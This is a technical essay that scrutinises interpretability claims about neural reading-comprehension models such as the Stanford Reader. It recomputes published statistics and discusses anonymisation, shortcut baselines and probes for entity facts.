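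The agreement on answers also weakens when two candidates receive similar attention, because individual inner products differ from their averages. If a receives 0.42 of the attention and b receives 0.38, each at a single mention, the expected lead of a is 0.04 × 11.23, or 0.45. If the variances in the table are accurate and the deviations are independent, the standard deviation of that lead is about 1.1. If the deviations are also roughly normal, the Stanford Reader would prefer b about one time in three, although a has more attention. Wang and colleagues don't make this calculation, nor do they report how often the reader's answer is the entity with the most attention, which would test the agreement directly.

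### Heat maps

To illustrate the averages, Wang and colleagues randomly picked a CNN article about the siege of a kosher supermarket. The question was which gunman carried out the attack from which people "hid in a cold room". For several candidates, they coloured each word of the article according to the softmax of e_o(a) · h_t over all positions. They judged from the colours that each output embedding picks out the places where its identifier occurs.

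The softmax makes such a picture look cleaner than the underlying numbers. A position with a product of 10.66 receives about 75,000 times the weight of one at −0.57, and about 4,200 times the weight of one at 2.32. The leakage to neighbouring words is a quarter of the full effect in the raw products, but it would be invisible after the softmax. Coloring the words by the raw products would have been more informative.

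Another set of maps shows the attention weights α_t of the Stanford Reader, the Gated-Attention Reader and the Attention Sum Reader on a different article. All three readers put essentially all their attention on entity identifiers. This is easy to explain for the Attention Sum Reader, because attention on an ordinary word counts towards no candidate and its probability is lost. The Stanford Reader has no such explicit penalty, but its measured constants also favour attention on entity identifiers. Moving 0.1 of its attention from an ordinary word to a mention of the right answer raises that answer's score by about 1.12.

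If this pattern holds beyond the one article, inner products at ordinary words hardly affect any answer, because the Stanford Reader multiplies them by attention weights close to zero. But a large inner product with e_o(a) at a mention of some other entity b could lead to a wrong answer.

### Mentions of other entities

A reader could confuse entities quite badly without much changing the average of −0.57, because about 94% of the products in that average involve ordinary words. At each entity mention, one candidate is the entity mentioned and about 25 are not. Multiplying 222,001 mentions by 25.5 gives about 5.7 million products of a candidate with a mention of a different entity, or about 6% of the 93 million products outside mentions of a. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since long passages have both more mentions and more candidates.

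The variance limits how far apart the group means can be, although the paper doesn't use it this way. If two groups make up 6% and 94% of a sample and their means differ by d, this difference contributes about 0.057d² to the variance. The total variance is 1.59, so d can't exceed about 5.3. The average product at mentions of other entities is therefore at most about 4.4, and it could be that high only if the products didn't vary at all within each group, which is implausible.

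This rules out serious confusion on average. In the example with attention of 0.5 and 0.3, a value of 4.4 at other entities' mentions would reduce a's lead from 2.25 to 1.25. But 4.4 is far from zero, and the measured figures are compatible with any value below it. An average can also hide pairs of identifiers with similar codes. A separate figure for mentions of other entities would have answered the question without new data.

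### Retaining an identifier and referring to an entity

Where the passage mentions entity24, the network receives that identifier as input, so a large inner product there shows only that the network retains it. Under the predication hypothesis, h_t should point to the entity that the passage describes at t, even if the passage doesn't name it there.

The siege article contains a suitable test. It introduces the gunman as entity47, describes how he stormed the supermarket, and continues with "he was killed in the police operation". The pronoun refers to entity47, but the software that inserted the identifiers did not replace it with one. A network that represents statements about entities would plausibly point to entity47 at "he" or at "killed". The table counts both positions among the 93 million others, where a handful of large values would barely change the average.

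The same article has a control for simple leakage. After introducing an employee, entity56, it reports that "he had risked his life to hide 15 customers" from entity47. A reader that tracks reference should point to entity56 at this "he", even though entity47 occurs a few words later. A pointer that depended only on distance would follow whichever identifier was nearby.

The published figure of 2.32 for neighbouring words doesn't show whether the network encodes predicates or merely leaks information about entities into nearby hidden states. In "entity52 gave entity24 a rousing applause", "gave" is next to both identifiers, so a network that merely leaks would produce a raised product for both. To distinguish the two, one would have to sort neighbours by whether they say something about the entity, and compare words at equal distances.

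None of this counts against the account of how the Stanford Reader chooses answers, because retention is enough for that account. The figures leave open the stronger reading, that the hidden state is a statement *about* someone.

### The output embeddings compared with one another

Wang and colleagues also computed the inner products of the output embeddings with themselves and with each other. An embedding's product with itself averages 169, and the product of two different embeddings averages 25.6. Since a vector's product with itself is its squared length, a typical output embedding has a length of about 13. The cosine between two different embeddings is typically 25.6/169, or about 0.15, which is an angle of about 81 degrees.

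They call this near-orthogonality and count it as further evidence for the prediction. They reason that if e_o(a) is a weighted sum of the hidden states h_t at mentions of a, then e_o(b) · e_o(a) is a weighted sum of the products e_o(b) · h_t. If the prediction holds, each of these products is zero, so the two output embeddings must be orthogonal. This argument depends on the weighted-sum assumption, and the converse doesn't follow, because output embeddings can be orthogonal for other reasons.

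They also suggest that the average hidden state at mentions of a should be approximately equal to e_o(a). Their measurements rule this out if it is taken literally. If the average hidden state were e_o(a), its inner product with e_o(a) would be 169, but the measured value is 10.66. The two vectors also can't be equal in a network with 128 entries per hidden state. Each entry of an LSTM or GRU state lies between −1 and 1, so the vector can't be longer than √128, or about 11.3, while e_o(a) has a length of about 13.

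The average hidden state could still point in the same direction as e_o(a) but be much shorter. It would then equal about 0.063 times e_o(a), because 10.66 / 169 is about 0.063. One could check this by measuring the average inner product between the hidden states at mentions of a and the output embedding of a different candidate b, which should be about 0.063 × 25.6, or 1.6. That is well below the limit of 4.4, so the published figures are consistent with this possibility but don't confirm it.

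The component of a hidden state along e_o(a) has an average length of only 10.66/13, or 0.82, so the large inner products at mentions are largely due to the length of the output embeddings. Wang and colleagues do not report the length of the hidden states, so the share of h_t that the identifier takes up is unknown.

### Whether the entity subspace leaves room for anything else

The hypothesis requires the output embeddings to leave some dimensions free for S, the subspace for predicates. One can estimate how many dimensions the embeddings need by using their inner products with one another, though Wang and colleagues did not do so.

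Adding the same vector to every output embedding changes every candidate's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the answer. We can therefore subtract the average embedding from each one. This lowers the typical inner product of an embedding with itself from 169 to about 143.4 and brings the average inner product of two different embeddings close to zero. The second average must be near zero because the embeddings sum to zero after the subtraction, so the informative measurement is how widely those products spread around it.

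Let G be the matrix of all these products for n identifiers. The number of dimensions r that the embeddings span satisfies

r ≥ (tr G)² / ‖G‖²

Here tr G is the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the squared lengths, and ‖G‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. G has exactly r non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to tr G, and their squares add up to ‖G‖². For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when all r eigenvalues are equal, and it is then (tr G)²/r. So ‖G‖² is at least (tr G)²/r, which gives the bound.

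Wang and colleagues report a "variance" of 17.2 for the inner products of different embeddings. With n = 550, the numerator is (550 × 143.4)², or about 6.22 billion. The denominator is 550 × 143.4² for the diagonal entries plus 550 × 549 × 17.2 for the off-diagonal entries, or about 16.5 million. The embeddings would then need at least 377 dimensions.

The output embeddings can't have that many dimensions. Each has as many entries as a hidden state, and the hidden size of 128 that Chen and colleagues give for CNN already includes both reading directions. Wang and colleagues state in their appendix that they followed this setting for the Stanford Reader. They list a hidden size of 256 for the Gated-Attention Reader on CNN, which would still be too small. Even the largest hidden size in the appendix, 384, which they used on other datasets, would leave only seven dimensions for predicates.

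The 17.2 is probably a standard deviation mislabeled as a variance. Squaring it raises the denominator to about 101 million and lowers the bound to about 62 dimensions, which fits easily. The exact number of identifiers matters little. With 500, the figure Wang and colleagues give in this version, the two bounds are 353 and 61. If the label is an error, it was still uncorrected in 2020, when Onishi again called 17.2 a variance.

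On this reading, the output embeddings use at least 62 of 128 dimensions, which leaves at most 66 for S, enough for the hypothesis to be possible. But the embeddings would use exactly 62 only if they were spread evenly over 62 dimensions and had no component in the others. They may well have small components in all 128, in which case no direction is orthogonal to all of them and the exact division into S and E fails. An approximate division could still hold, with the entities mostly in some directions and the predicates mostly in others. The singular values of the output embeddings, which measure how far they extend along each independent direction, would show whether there is a sharp drop after some number of dimensions or a gradual decline.

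The same correction affects the claim that the embeddings are nearly orthogonal. With a standard deviation of 17.2, a typical cosine between two embeddings, after subtracting their average, is 17.2/143.4, or 0.12. Two random directions in 128 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√128, or about 0.09. The trained embeddings are slightly less orthogonal than random vectors, so their angles are not evidence that training arranged them in any special way.

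If the main table has the same error, its spreads are wider than they appear. The limit on the average product at mentions of other entities would rise from 4.4 to about 5.7. The difference between 10.66 and −0.57 would be about five standard deviations of the values at mentions, and the main result would still hold.

### The question vector and the attention

Wang and colleagues' remaining prediction is that the question vector contains no pointer to a particular candidate, since reshuffling the identifiers should not change where the Stanford Reader attends.

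The reported average cosine is −0.03 between h_q and the output embeddings of the candidates, and 0.22 between h_q and the hidden states at entity mentions. An average near zero is weak evidence on its own. If half of the candidates had a cosine of 0.2 with h_q and the other half −0.2, the average would be zero and the variance 0.04, but h_q would still be more aligned with the first half.

How much this worry matters depends on whether 0.04 is a variance or a standard deviation. In 128 dimensions, a question vector unrelated to the output embeddings would have typical cosines of about 0.09 with them. If 0.04 is a variance, the typical cosine is about 0.20, more than twice the chance level, and question vectors point strongly towards some candidates or away from them, which would contradict the prediction. If 0.04 is a standard deviation, the typical cosine is about 0.05, and question vectors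 are closer to orthogonal to the output embeddings than chance would explain, which would support the prediction. The label that distinguishes these readings is probably wrong elsewhere in the paper. The standard-deviation reading seems more likely to me, but only measurements on the trained network could settle it.

The two readings also differ on whether the question vector could strongly mark the entities that the question names. Suppose one of the 26 candidates appears in the question and has a cosine of −0.78 with h_q, while the other 25 have cosines of zero. The average is then −0.03 and the variance is 0.02. So a variance of 0.04 allows a strong effect concentrated on a single candidate per question, whereas a standard deviation of 0.04 limits a lone exception to a cosine about 0.2 away from the rest.

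Both cosines in the table use h_q, but the attention uses W h_q, so even the favourable reading concerns the wrong vector. A more direct test would present one passage under several assignments of identifiers and record how much the attention at each position changes. This would follow the original argument and avoid the subspaces.

The 0.22 is hard to interpret for the same reason, and also because it is an average over all entity mentions, most of which have nothing to do with the question. Separate averages for mentions of the right answer and for all other mentions would have measured how well the question matches the relevant statement.

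### What the rest of the hidden state contains

Every inner product with an output embedding concerns the entity identifier. The reader has no similar learned vectors for predicates, such as one for "received applause" and another for "was killed", that an experimenter could compare with h_t. The closest equivalent is W h_q, which changes with each question.

The attention weights do provide some evidence. To choose correctly among about 26 candidates, the reader has to give more attention to the right mentions than to the wrong ones. The identifiers are arbitrary and cannot help it do so, so the hidden states must contain something about the context that bears on the question. But that information could be just the nearby words. Chen and colleagues discuss another group's memory network that uses a window of only five words around each candidate and around the blank, and has no recurrent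 network. Its best single version answered 66.8% of the CNN test questions correctly, about six points below the Stanford Reader.

None of the measurements would distinguish a record of such neighbouring words from a representation of who applauded whom. A test of this would have to compare h_t · W h_q at the two identifiers in sentences like "entity52 gave entity24 a rousing applause", first for a question about who received the applause and then for one about who gave it. One could run this test with a fork of Chen and colleagues' code, *rc-cnn-dailymail*, which includes a reader already trained on the CNN questions. Wang and colleagues do not report measuring whether the remainder of h_t encodes the right predicate.

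## Accuracy when references are marked, and when shortcuts are available

Besides measuring hidden states, Wang and colleagues tested how changing the readers and their input affected accuracy. If the Stanford Reader relies on pointers to entities, it should do badly where such pointers are hard to learn and better where the input supplies them. The team tested this prediction on Who-did-What, which keeps people's real names and offers at most five candidate answers per question.

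| Reader | Text | Test accuracy | With surface features and better marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Reader | names | 45.8% | – |
| Stanford Reader | anonymised | 64.5% | 69.2% |
| One-Hot Pointer Reader | names with markers | 64.4% | 68.7% |
| Attentive Reader | anonymised | 55.5% | – |
| Attention Sum Reader | names | 58.8% | – |
| Gated-Attention Reader | names | 59.6% | 72.8% |

Guessing gets about 32% of the questions right, and two people who answered a sample of 100 got 84%. Onishi describes a simple program that puts each candidate into the blank and picks the one whose completed question is worded most like a sentence in the passage. It got 47%, and the Stanford Reader did slightly worse with real names. When Wang and colleagues replaced the names with identifiers and retrained the Stanford Reader, its accuracy rose by almost 19 points.

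With 10,000 test questions, the sampling error of each figure is about half a point, so the anonymised Stanford Reader and the One-Hot Pointer Reader are tied. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

### A reader with built-in entity dimensions

The One-Hot Pointer Reader leaves the names in the text and attaches a marker to each mention of a candidate. It numbers the candidates from 1 to 5 and extends the embedding of every word in the passage:

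ē(w_t) = [e(w_t), e′(i_t)]

Here e(w_t) is the ordinary word embedding and i_t is the index of the candidate mentioned at position t. The marker e′(i) has five entries, of which the i-th is 1 and the rest are 0. In the question about the Tottenham striker, each mention of Keane gets (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), each mention of Berbatov gets (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and words that mention neither get five zeros.

The LSTM, the attention and the passage vector o work as in the Stanford Reader, but the model has no learned output embeddings. The last five entries of o are the candidates' scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. The LSTM must therefore learn to carry each marker from the input to the matching coordinate of the hidden state.

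Onishi writes the score of candidate i as [0, e′(i)] · o. The vector [0, e′(i)] has the form that the predication hypothesis gives to an output embedding, [0, s(c)], with the entity subspace E fixed in advance as five coordinates. The first version of the paper therefore describes its pointer readers as enforcing the division into S and E, but this design enforces it only partly. Nothing keeps information about the context out of the five entity coordinates or prevents the question vector from using them when it computes attention.

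The design also limits how confident the model can be. The entries of o, like those of the hidden states, lie between −1 and 1, so with five candidates the published formula can't give any of them a probability above e/(e + 4e⁻¹), or about 0.65. The Stanford Reader has no such limit because its output embeddings can grow long. Their equal accuracy suggests that the extra confidence does little to help the Stanford Reader choose the right answer.

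Wang and colleagues count the pointer reader's performance as further support for their analysis. The result shows that dedicated entity coordinates are sufficient for 64.4% accuracy, but not that the Stanford Reader develops such coordinates on its own, since two equally accurate networks can work differently inside. For example, the Attention Sum Reader came within about three points of the Stanford Reader on CNN, although its hidden states need no entity part. If similar accuracy implied similar structure, we could argue from the same kind of evidence both that the Stanford Reader has an entity subspace and that it lacks one.

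### Why anonymisation helps

Anonymisation changes three things at once, as Wang and colleagues point out.

Anonymizing names reduces the number of output embeddings. The larger Who-did-What training set has a vocabulary of 347,406 words, and the test questions come from more recent articles, so many test candidates never appeared as candidates in training. Without anonymization, the Stanford Reader never adjusts the output embeddings of those names, so their scores are arbitrary. Memory Networks and the original Attentive Reader reduce this problem by scoring the whole vocabulary during training.

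Replacing names with identifiers such as "entity24" also removes what the names mean. The embedding of "Berbatov", for example, can carry a nationality and a profession, which belong with the predicates. Wang and colleagues suggest that removing this information may make it easier to separate S from E.

Finally, it supplies reference information, since the identifiers mark each candidate's mentions.

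The jump from 45.8% to 64.5% mixes all three effects. The pointer reader keeps the original words, so the loss of meaning can't explain its gain. Meaning could still matter despite the tie with the anonymised Stanford Reader, because knowledge about people might help with some questions and hinder the separation of S and E by about as much. The pointer reader also changes both the output embeddings and the reference information. Separating their effects would require a reader that adds the markers to the input but keeps a learned output embedding for every name, and Wang and colleagues report no such reader.

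The Attention Sum Reader uses a list of mentions and the original names, and has no output embeddings. It scored 13 points above the Stanford Reader on the same text and 5.6 points below the pointer reader. The pointer reader may do better because it receives the markers as input, where they can influence the hidden states of neighbouring words. But the two networks also differ in their recurrent units and attention formulas.

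Only one of the reported comparisons changes the quality of the reference information and little else. Wang and colleagues anonymised Who-did-What once by searching for exact copies of the candidates' names and once with software that recognises names in context. Accuracy was about 2 points higher with the second method. Better marking therefore improves accuracy by itself, but this comparison can't show how much of the 19 points comes from having any marking at all.

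Onishi's comparison of Who-did-What with CNN poses a problem for the hypothesis. Accuracy falls from 73% on CNN to 65% on Who-did-What for the Stanford Reader, from 70% to 59% for the Attention Sum Reader, and from 74% to 60% for the Gated-Attention Reader, taking the better of his two Who-did-What results for each. He suggests that the last two fall further because they add up attention over mentions, which favours frequent candidates, and Who-did-What excludes many questions whose answer was the most frequent person. But under the hypothesis, the Stanford Reader follows the same rule, so it should gain as much from frequent answers on CNN and lose as much when those questions are removed.

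Either the two kinds of reader choose answers less similarly than the hypothesis implies, or the falls in accuracy have another cause. An obvious possible cause is that the Stanford Reader received anonymised text on Who-did-What, while the other two readers received names. Running all three on the anonymised version would help decide between these explanations.

### Passing on hidden states instead of attention

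For the WikiHop questions, Onishi built the explicit reference design into a transformer. His model starts from BERT, a transformer already trained on a large amount of general text. It reads each paragraph separately, together with the question. For each candidate c, it adds up the hidden states at all mentions of c, and it does the same for the entity q_e named in the question:

score(c) = θ · f( Σ_k [ Σ_{t ∈ R(q_e,p_k)} h_t , Σ_{t ∈ R(c,p_k)} h_t ] )

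Here p_k is the k-th paragraph, f is a fully connected network layer and θ is a learned vector of weights.

Unlike the Attention Sum Reader, this model computes the score from only the hidden states at the mentions. If a paragraph places Mumbai in India, the model can use this fact only if the vectors at "India", or at the entity in the question, reflect it. Those vectors must therefore hold more than an identifier, and they nearly have to contain a predicate part.

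Because the transformer reads the question along with the paragraph, the vector at "India" may contain only an estimate of how well India fits the question. The Stanford Reader encodes the passage without the question, so its hidden states can't contain such an estimate. Success on WikiHop is therefore weak evidence that a network represents the properties stated in a passage before it receives the question.

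Onishi's model reached 77.4% on the development set with anonymised names. Longformer-base, a transformer of similar size designed for long texts, reached 75.0% with real names. Onishi's model has no test figure because WikiHop provides no anonymised test set. The highest test accuracy he lists is 81.9%, for the larger version of Longformer.

To see what the sum over paragraphs contributes, he trained a version that scores the candidates in each paragraph separately and picks the highest-scoring one overall. It reached 69.4%, and he attributes the 8-point difference to context from beyond a single paragraph. It isn't obvious how a sum could connect two paragraphs, but perhaps the vector for the Hanging Gardens encodes "is in Mumbai", the vector for India encodes "contains Mumbai", and f compares the two. Each vector would then encode a relation to Mumbai as a property of a single entity.

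But the difference has less interesting explanations too. A candidate mentioned in many paragraphs contributes more vectors to the sum, so the full model can use frequency across paragraphs, which the separate version can't. The separate version is also trained to prefer the right answer in every paragraph, even those with no evidence for it. It still answers 69.4% of questions correctly, so the model can answer most WikiHop questions without combining its encodings of different paragraphs, although the dataset's creators meant the questions to require several paragraphs.

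In another test, Onishi gave the model only the paragraphs that mention the right answer, and accuracy rose to 96.9%. He notes that this removes most of the wrong candidates. It also means that the right answer appears in every remaining paragraph, so picking the candidate that appears in the most paragraphs would often be enough.

### Training a reader to track entities

An experimenter can also leave the architecture mostly unchanged and train the network to keep track of entities. *Entity Tracking Improves Cloze-style Reading Comprehension* (Hoang, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) does this with a simplified Attention Sum Reader and anonymised names. It uses two fiction datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a four- or five-sentence passage from a novel. In the named-entity part of the Children's Book Test, it reads 20 sentences and predicts a name missing from the next.

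In one LAMBADA example, Julie is driving and talking to a friend, Marsh, about a teenager called Amy. The passage ends mid-quotation with "do n't apologize for me," and the missing word is "julie". To fill in the blank, a reader has to work out who is speaking and to whom, because the nearby words don't determine the answer.

Hoang and colleagues tried two additional training tasks. In one, the network predicts each repeated name from the text before it. In the other, modelled on the One-Hot Pointer Reader, it predicts the entity's number in order of introduction, so that Julie is 1, Amy is 2 and Marsh is 3. A learned linear map computes this number from the hidden state, so the task rewards the network for keeping an entity pointer in a form that a linear readout can find. The Attention Sum design doesn't otherwise require this.

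| Training | LAMBADA test | Children's Book Test, names |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 55.6% | 70.0% |
| Repeated names | 56.9% | 72.2% |
| Entity numbers | 57.3% | 72.6% |
| Added features | 59.1% | 72.4% |
| Features and repeated names | 59.2% | 74.4% |
| Features and entity numbers | 58.5% | 72.4% |

The added features include the likely speaker of each quotation, guessed by simple rules, and whether a word for a person is the same as the previous one. Hoang and colleagues report that once the reader has these features, the numbering task brings no benefit on the test sets. The task may teach the network much the same information as the features. Using the two additional tasks together didn't help either.

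The gains are larger on questions where tracking entities matters more. On LAMBADA validation questions whose answer is the speaker of a quotation, the plain reader scored 74.8%. Either task alone raised this to about 78%, and the features together with repeated names raised it to 83.0%. The plain reader evidently lacked some usable information about entities. This is only weak evidence about the Stanford Reader, though, because the plain reader here has an explicit list of mentions and doesn't need pointers. Hoang and colleagues didn't measure the hidden states, so the gains don't show what form the information took.

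They suggested that plain networks have difficulty learning long-distance relations between entities and may need either features or better pre-training. Later evidence favours pre-training. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports human-level entity tracking in narratives at 410 million parameters, with higher accuracy in larger models. These models are pre-trained, so the result doesn't apply to a small recurrent network trained only on cloze questions.

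### Whether matching words would be enough

Better marking and tracking of references help a model identify entities. They would help just as much if the rest of its hidden state recorded only nearby words, rather than predicates applied to those entities. Such a model would compare the words around each mention with the words around the blank, count words with similar embeddings as partial matches, and choose the entity with the best match. It would have to track which entity occurs where, but it would never represent a property as belonging to an entity.

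Chen and colleagues sorted 100 CNN questions by type and compared their neural reader with their feature-based classifier on each type. Their results give some idea of how far this strategy could go.

| Type of question | Questions | Classifier correct | Neural reader correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording around the blank | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clues | 19 | 14 | 17 |
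| Several sentences needed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coreference errors | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |

The classifier depends heavily on literal matches. Its most important feature is whether the one or two words beside a candidate also appear beside the blank. Removing this feature lowered development accuracy from 67.1% to 60.5%, while removing the candidate's frequency instead lowered it to 63.7%.

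Another feature records whether the candidate and the blank have the same grammatical relation to the same word, for example whether both are the subject of "received". Of all the features, this comes closest to a one-place predicate, because it distinguishes the person who received something from the person who gave it. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. The features overlap, so this drop understates how useful the feature would be alone, but literal matching clearly provides much of the same benefit on CNN.

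The neural reader's advantage comes almost entirely from paraphrases and partial clues. In one paraphrase, the question is "X says he understands why entity0 wo n't play at his tournament". The passage quotes entity3, on the website of "his" event, as saying that entity0 phoned to say he wouldn't be playing. A hidden state at entity3 might represent him as the host whose event entity0 will miss. But a word matcher with good embeddings would also find "said" close to "says", "playing" close to "play" and "event" close to "tournament", all in the sentence that names entity3.

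Chen and colleagues conclude that neural networks are better at matching meaning when the wording differs. Both accounts predict this. The comparison is evidence against a matcher that recognises only identical words, but it does not rule out one that also recognises similar words.

### Adding the shortcuts to the input

Wang and colleagues also gave their readers some surface information directly. For each word they added four features:

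- whether the word occurs in the question;
- how often it occurs in the passage;
- how far into the passage it first occurs;
- whether the text around it matches the text around the blank.

The last column of the Who-did-What table shows the results. The Gated-Attention Reader's 13.2-point gain combines the effect of the features with the effect of anonymisation, which was large for the Stanford Reader. The higher score comes from text that Wang and colleagues had anonymised with the better name-recognition software, while the original 59.6% comes from text with real names. The gain is therefore weaker evidence that neural readers miss simple cues than its size suggests.

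The anonymised Stanford Reader offers a fairer comparison. It gained 4.7 points, of which the better marking may account for about 2, leaving perhaps 3 for the four features together. Wang and colleagues don't report results for each feature, so any of the four could be responsible.

The matching feature would be redundant for a reader that already compared all neighbouring words perfectly, so any gain from the feature would be evidence against a perfect word matcher. The reader could still be an imperfect word matcher, which is more plausible because the Stanford Reader has to compress each context into a fixed-length vector before comparing it with the question, and can easily lose the exact wording. The feature would also help a reader that represented predicates, because matching words are extra evidence that two statements have the same content.

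Who-did-What is hard to solve by literal matching because its makers removed passages with phrases too similar to those near the blank. In Onishi's comparison, simple programs based on word overlap and word distance scored between 46% and 51%. The anonymised Stanford Reader, trained on the smaller training set, reached 64%. It must use something those programs lack, but that could be learned word similarities, so its 13-point lead over the best of them doesn't show that it uses predicates.

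### Answering without the question or the passage

Some correct answers may involve no comparison between the question and the passage, either by words or by predicates. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, measured how many by spoiling one of the two inputs. For the passage-only condition, they paired each passage and its answer with a randomly chosen question. For the question-only condition, they kept the question and replaced the passage with random gibberish in which the candidates appeared at random places. The Gated-Attention Reader gave these results:

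| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Who-did-What, larger training set | 69.1% | 50.0% | 50.6% |

On CNN, accuracy falls by 39.5 points, to 38.3%, when the question is random. That is not far above the 33.2% from always choosing the most frequent entity. A reader therefore needs both the passage and the question for a large share of CNN questions, which makes CNN a reasonable place to look for representations of what a passage states about its entities.

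On Who-did-What, the fall is only 14.8 points. This is surprising because the dataset's makers had made the first-person and most-frequent-person rules about as accurate as guessing. A network can evidently still find other cues in the passage, or useful combinations of cues.

This weakens Wang and colleagues' argument from the pointer reader. Marking every candidate makes it easier to detect where each person appears, how often, and next to which words, without considering the question. Some of the improvement from 45.8% to 64.4% could come from these cues rather than from better matching of statements to questions. Kaushik and Lipton didn't test the pointer reader, but running it on the passage alone would show how much of its accuracy depends on comparing the passage with the question.

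The question-only results on Who-did-What probably reflect names. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the network memorises attributes of particular people. The network's 25.6% accuracy on CNN with a gibberish passage is harder to explain, because random guessing among 26 entities would give about 4% and shuffled identifiers carry no information about who is who. Frequency could explain the result if the gibberish preserved the number of times each candidate occurred, but Kaushik and Lipton don't say whether it did.

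### Questions on which the two accounts differ

Word matching and predication predict different answers only when the matching words are near the wrong entity. The applause sentence seems to be such a case, but a matcher that recorded each neighbouring word's position relative to the entity could handle it, since "gave" comes after entity52 and before entity24.

The window-based memory network that Chen and colleagues discuss uses a different set of word embeddings for each of the five positions in its window, so it could learn that an entity just after "gave" tends to be a receiver. Comparing the attention on the two identifiers in this one sentence would therefore show only that the Stanford Reader is sensitive to word order, not that it encodes predicates applied to entities.

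A more demanding test would put distance between an entity and its property. Suppose the passage reads "entity24, who had flown in overnight from a training camp in entity31, received a rousing applause", and the question asks who received applause. Because "received" comes right after entity31 but is separated from entity24 by eleven words, a matcher with a short window would choose entity31. A reader would choose entity24 if its hidden state there represented the property of receiving applause, and a bidirectional LSTM can in principle carry that information back across the clause.

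In a set of such questions, both entities would need to occur equally often and the identifiers would need to be shuffled, so that a reader could not infer the answer from frequency or identifiers. The nearer entity would also need to be the right one in some sentences, since a reader could otherwise succeed by always choosing the farther one. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report accuracy on questions of this kind.

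## Trained probes for facts about entities, and their controls

Questions like these would test a reader's answers, but an experimenter can also look for the predicate in the hidden state. The Stanford Reader's output embeddings pick out only identifiers, so the experimenter has to train a separate readout, called a probe, to find predicates.

### How a probe works and how it can mislead

The experimenter runs the finished network over many passages without changing its weights, saves the hidden state at each position of interest, and labels it. In the applause sentence, the label might be "received applause" at entity24 and "gave applause" at entity52. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from some of the saved states, and the experimenter measures its accuracy on the others. The usual choice is linear:

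p(y | h_t) = softmax(A h_t + b)

The matrix A has one row for each label. If we ignore the constants in b, the probe picks the label whose row has the largest inner product with h_t, much as the Stanford Reader picks an answer.

If the probe gets 90% of the labels right, the network may have computed who received the applause. Alternatively, the hidden state may just retain the previous word, "gave", and the probe may have learned from its training labels to guess the role from that word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, describe the extreme case, in which a representation preserves all the information in the sentence and a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can therefore learn any task from it.

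The labels may also be easy to guess. If most of the labelled people in a set of news articles are speaking, a probe that always answers "speaker" will score well whatever the hidden states contain. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the hidden states unless it is compared with a baseline.

### Facts that change after the text states them

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) trained probes on BART and T5 to detect facts about entities. Both models are transformers with an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that generates a continuation. Both had been pretrained on large amounts of general text, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned them on two small domains.

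An Alchemy text first states the contents of seven beakers, in the form "the first beaker has 2 green", and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix. The model learns to predict the next instruction. TextWorld texts are transcripts of a computer-generated game in which a player walks through rooms and handles objects. The facts in TextWorld are properties, such as a chest being open, and relations, such as a key being in the chest. Each can be true, false or unknown, since the player may not have explored everything. Training does not give the model a list of the current facts in either domain.

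The probe evaluates one proposition at a time, using one vector for the proposition and one for the entity. Li and colleagues get the proposition vector by writing the proposition as a sentence, such as "the first beaker has 1 red", running it through the same encoder and averaging the resulting vectors. They get the entity vector by averaging the encoder's vectors at certain tokens of the original text, selected by a rule they call the localizer. In Alchemy, the localizer picks the eight tokens of the beaker's initial description. In TextWorld, it picks every mention of the object, or of both objects if the proposition is a relation.

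If m_b is the averaged vector for beaker b, the Alchemy probe learns a matrix W and a vector d, and chooses the volume v and colour c that maximise

embed(b has v of c) · (W m_b + d)

The TextWorld probe combines its two vectors in a similar way but produces three scores, for true, false and unknown.

The localizer makes Alchemy a demanding test. Suppose the first beaker starts with 2 units of green and a later instruction drains both. The probed tokens still read "the first beaker has 2 green", but the correct label is "empty". The encoder can supply that label only if it has carried the later event back to the earlier words. Wang and colleagues detected only the input word itself at a mention, whereas Li and colleagues looked for changed facts that were not written at the probed words.

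| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, per beaker | Alchemy, all beakers | TextWorld, per entity | TextWorld, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| BART without fine-tuning | 69.3% | 1.1% | 91.1% | 23.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Untrained transformer | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
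| Most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

An entity (or pair of entities) counts as correct only if the probe gets every fact about it right. In Alchemy, the probe scores 75%, not far above the 62.7% for assuming that nothing changed. That baseline is high because most beakers don't change. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Kim and Schuster found in 2023 that trivial cases accounted for most of the accuracy that Li and colleagues had reported.

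The changed beakers are more informative because a baseline that assumes nothing changed gets all of them wrong. In their error analysis of BART, Li and colleagues report that the probe has an error rate of 13.3% on unchanged beakers and 44.6% on changed ones, so it gets 55.4% of the changed beakers right.

However, every wrong answer was either the beaker's initial contents or "empty". If most changed beakers end up empty, the hidden states might record only that something happened to a beaker, and the probe would still often be right. Li and colleagues don't report how many do. Breaking down the changed beakers by final contents would settle this.

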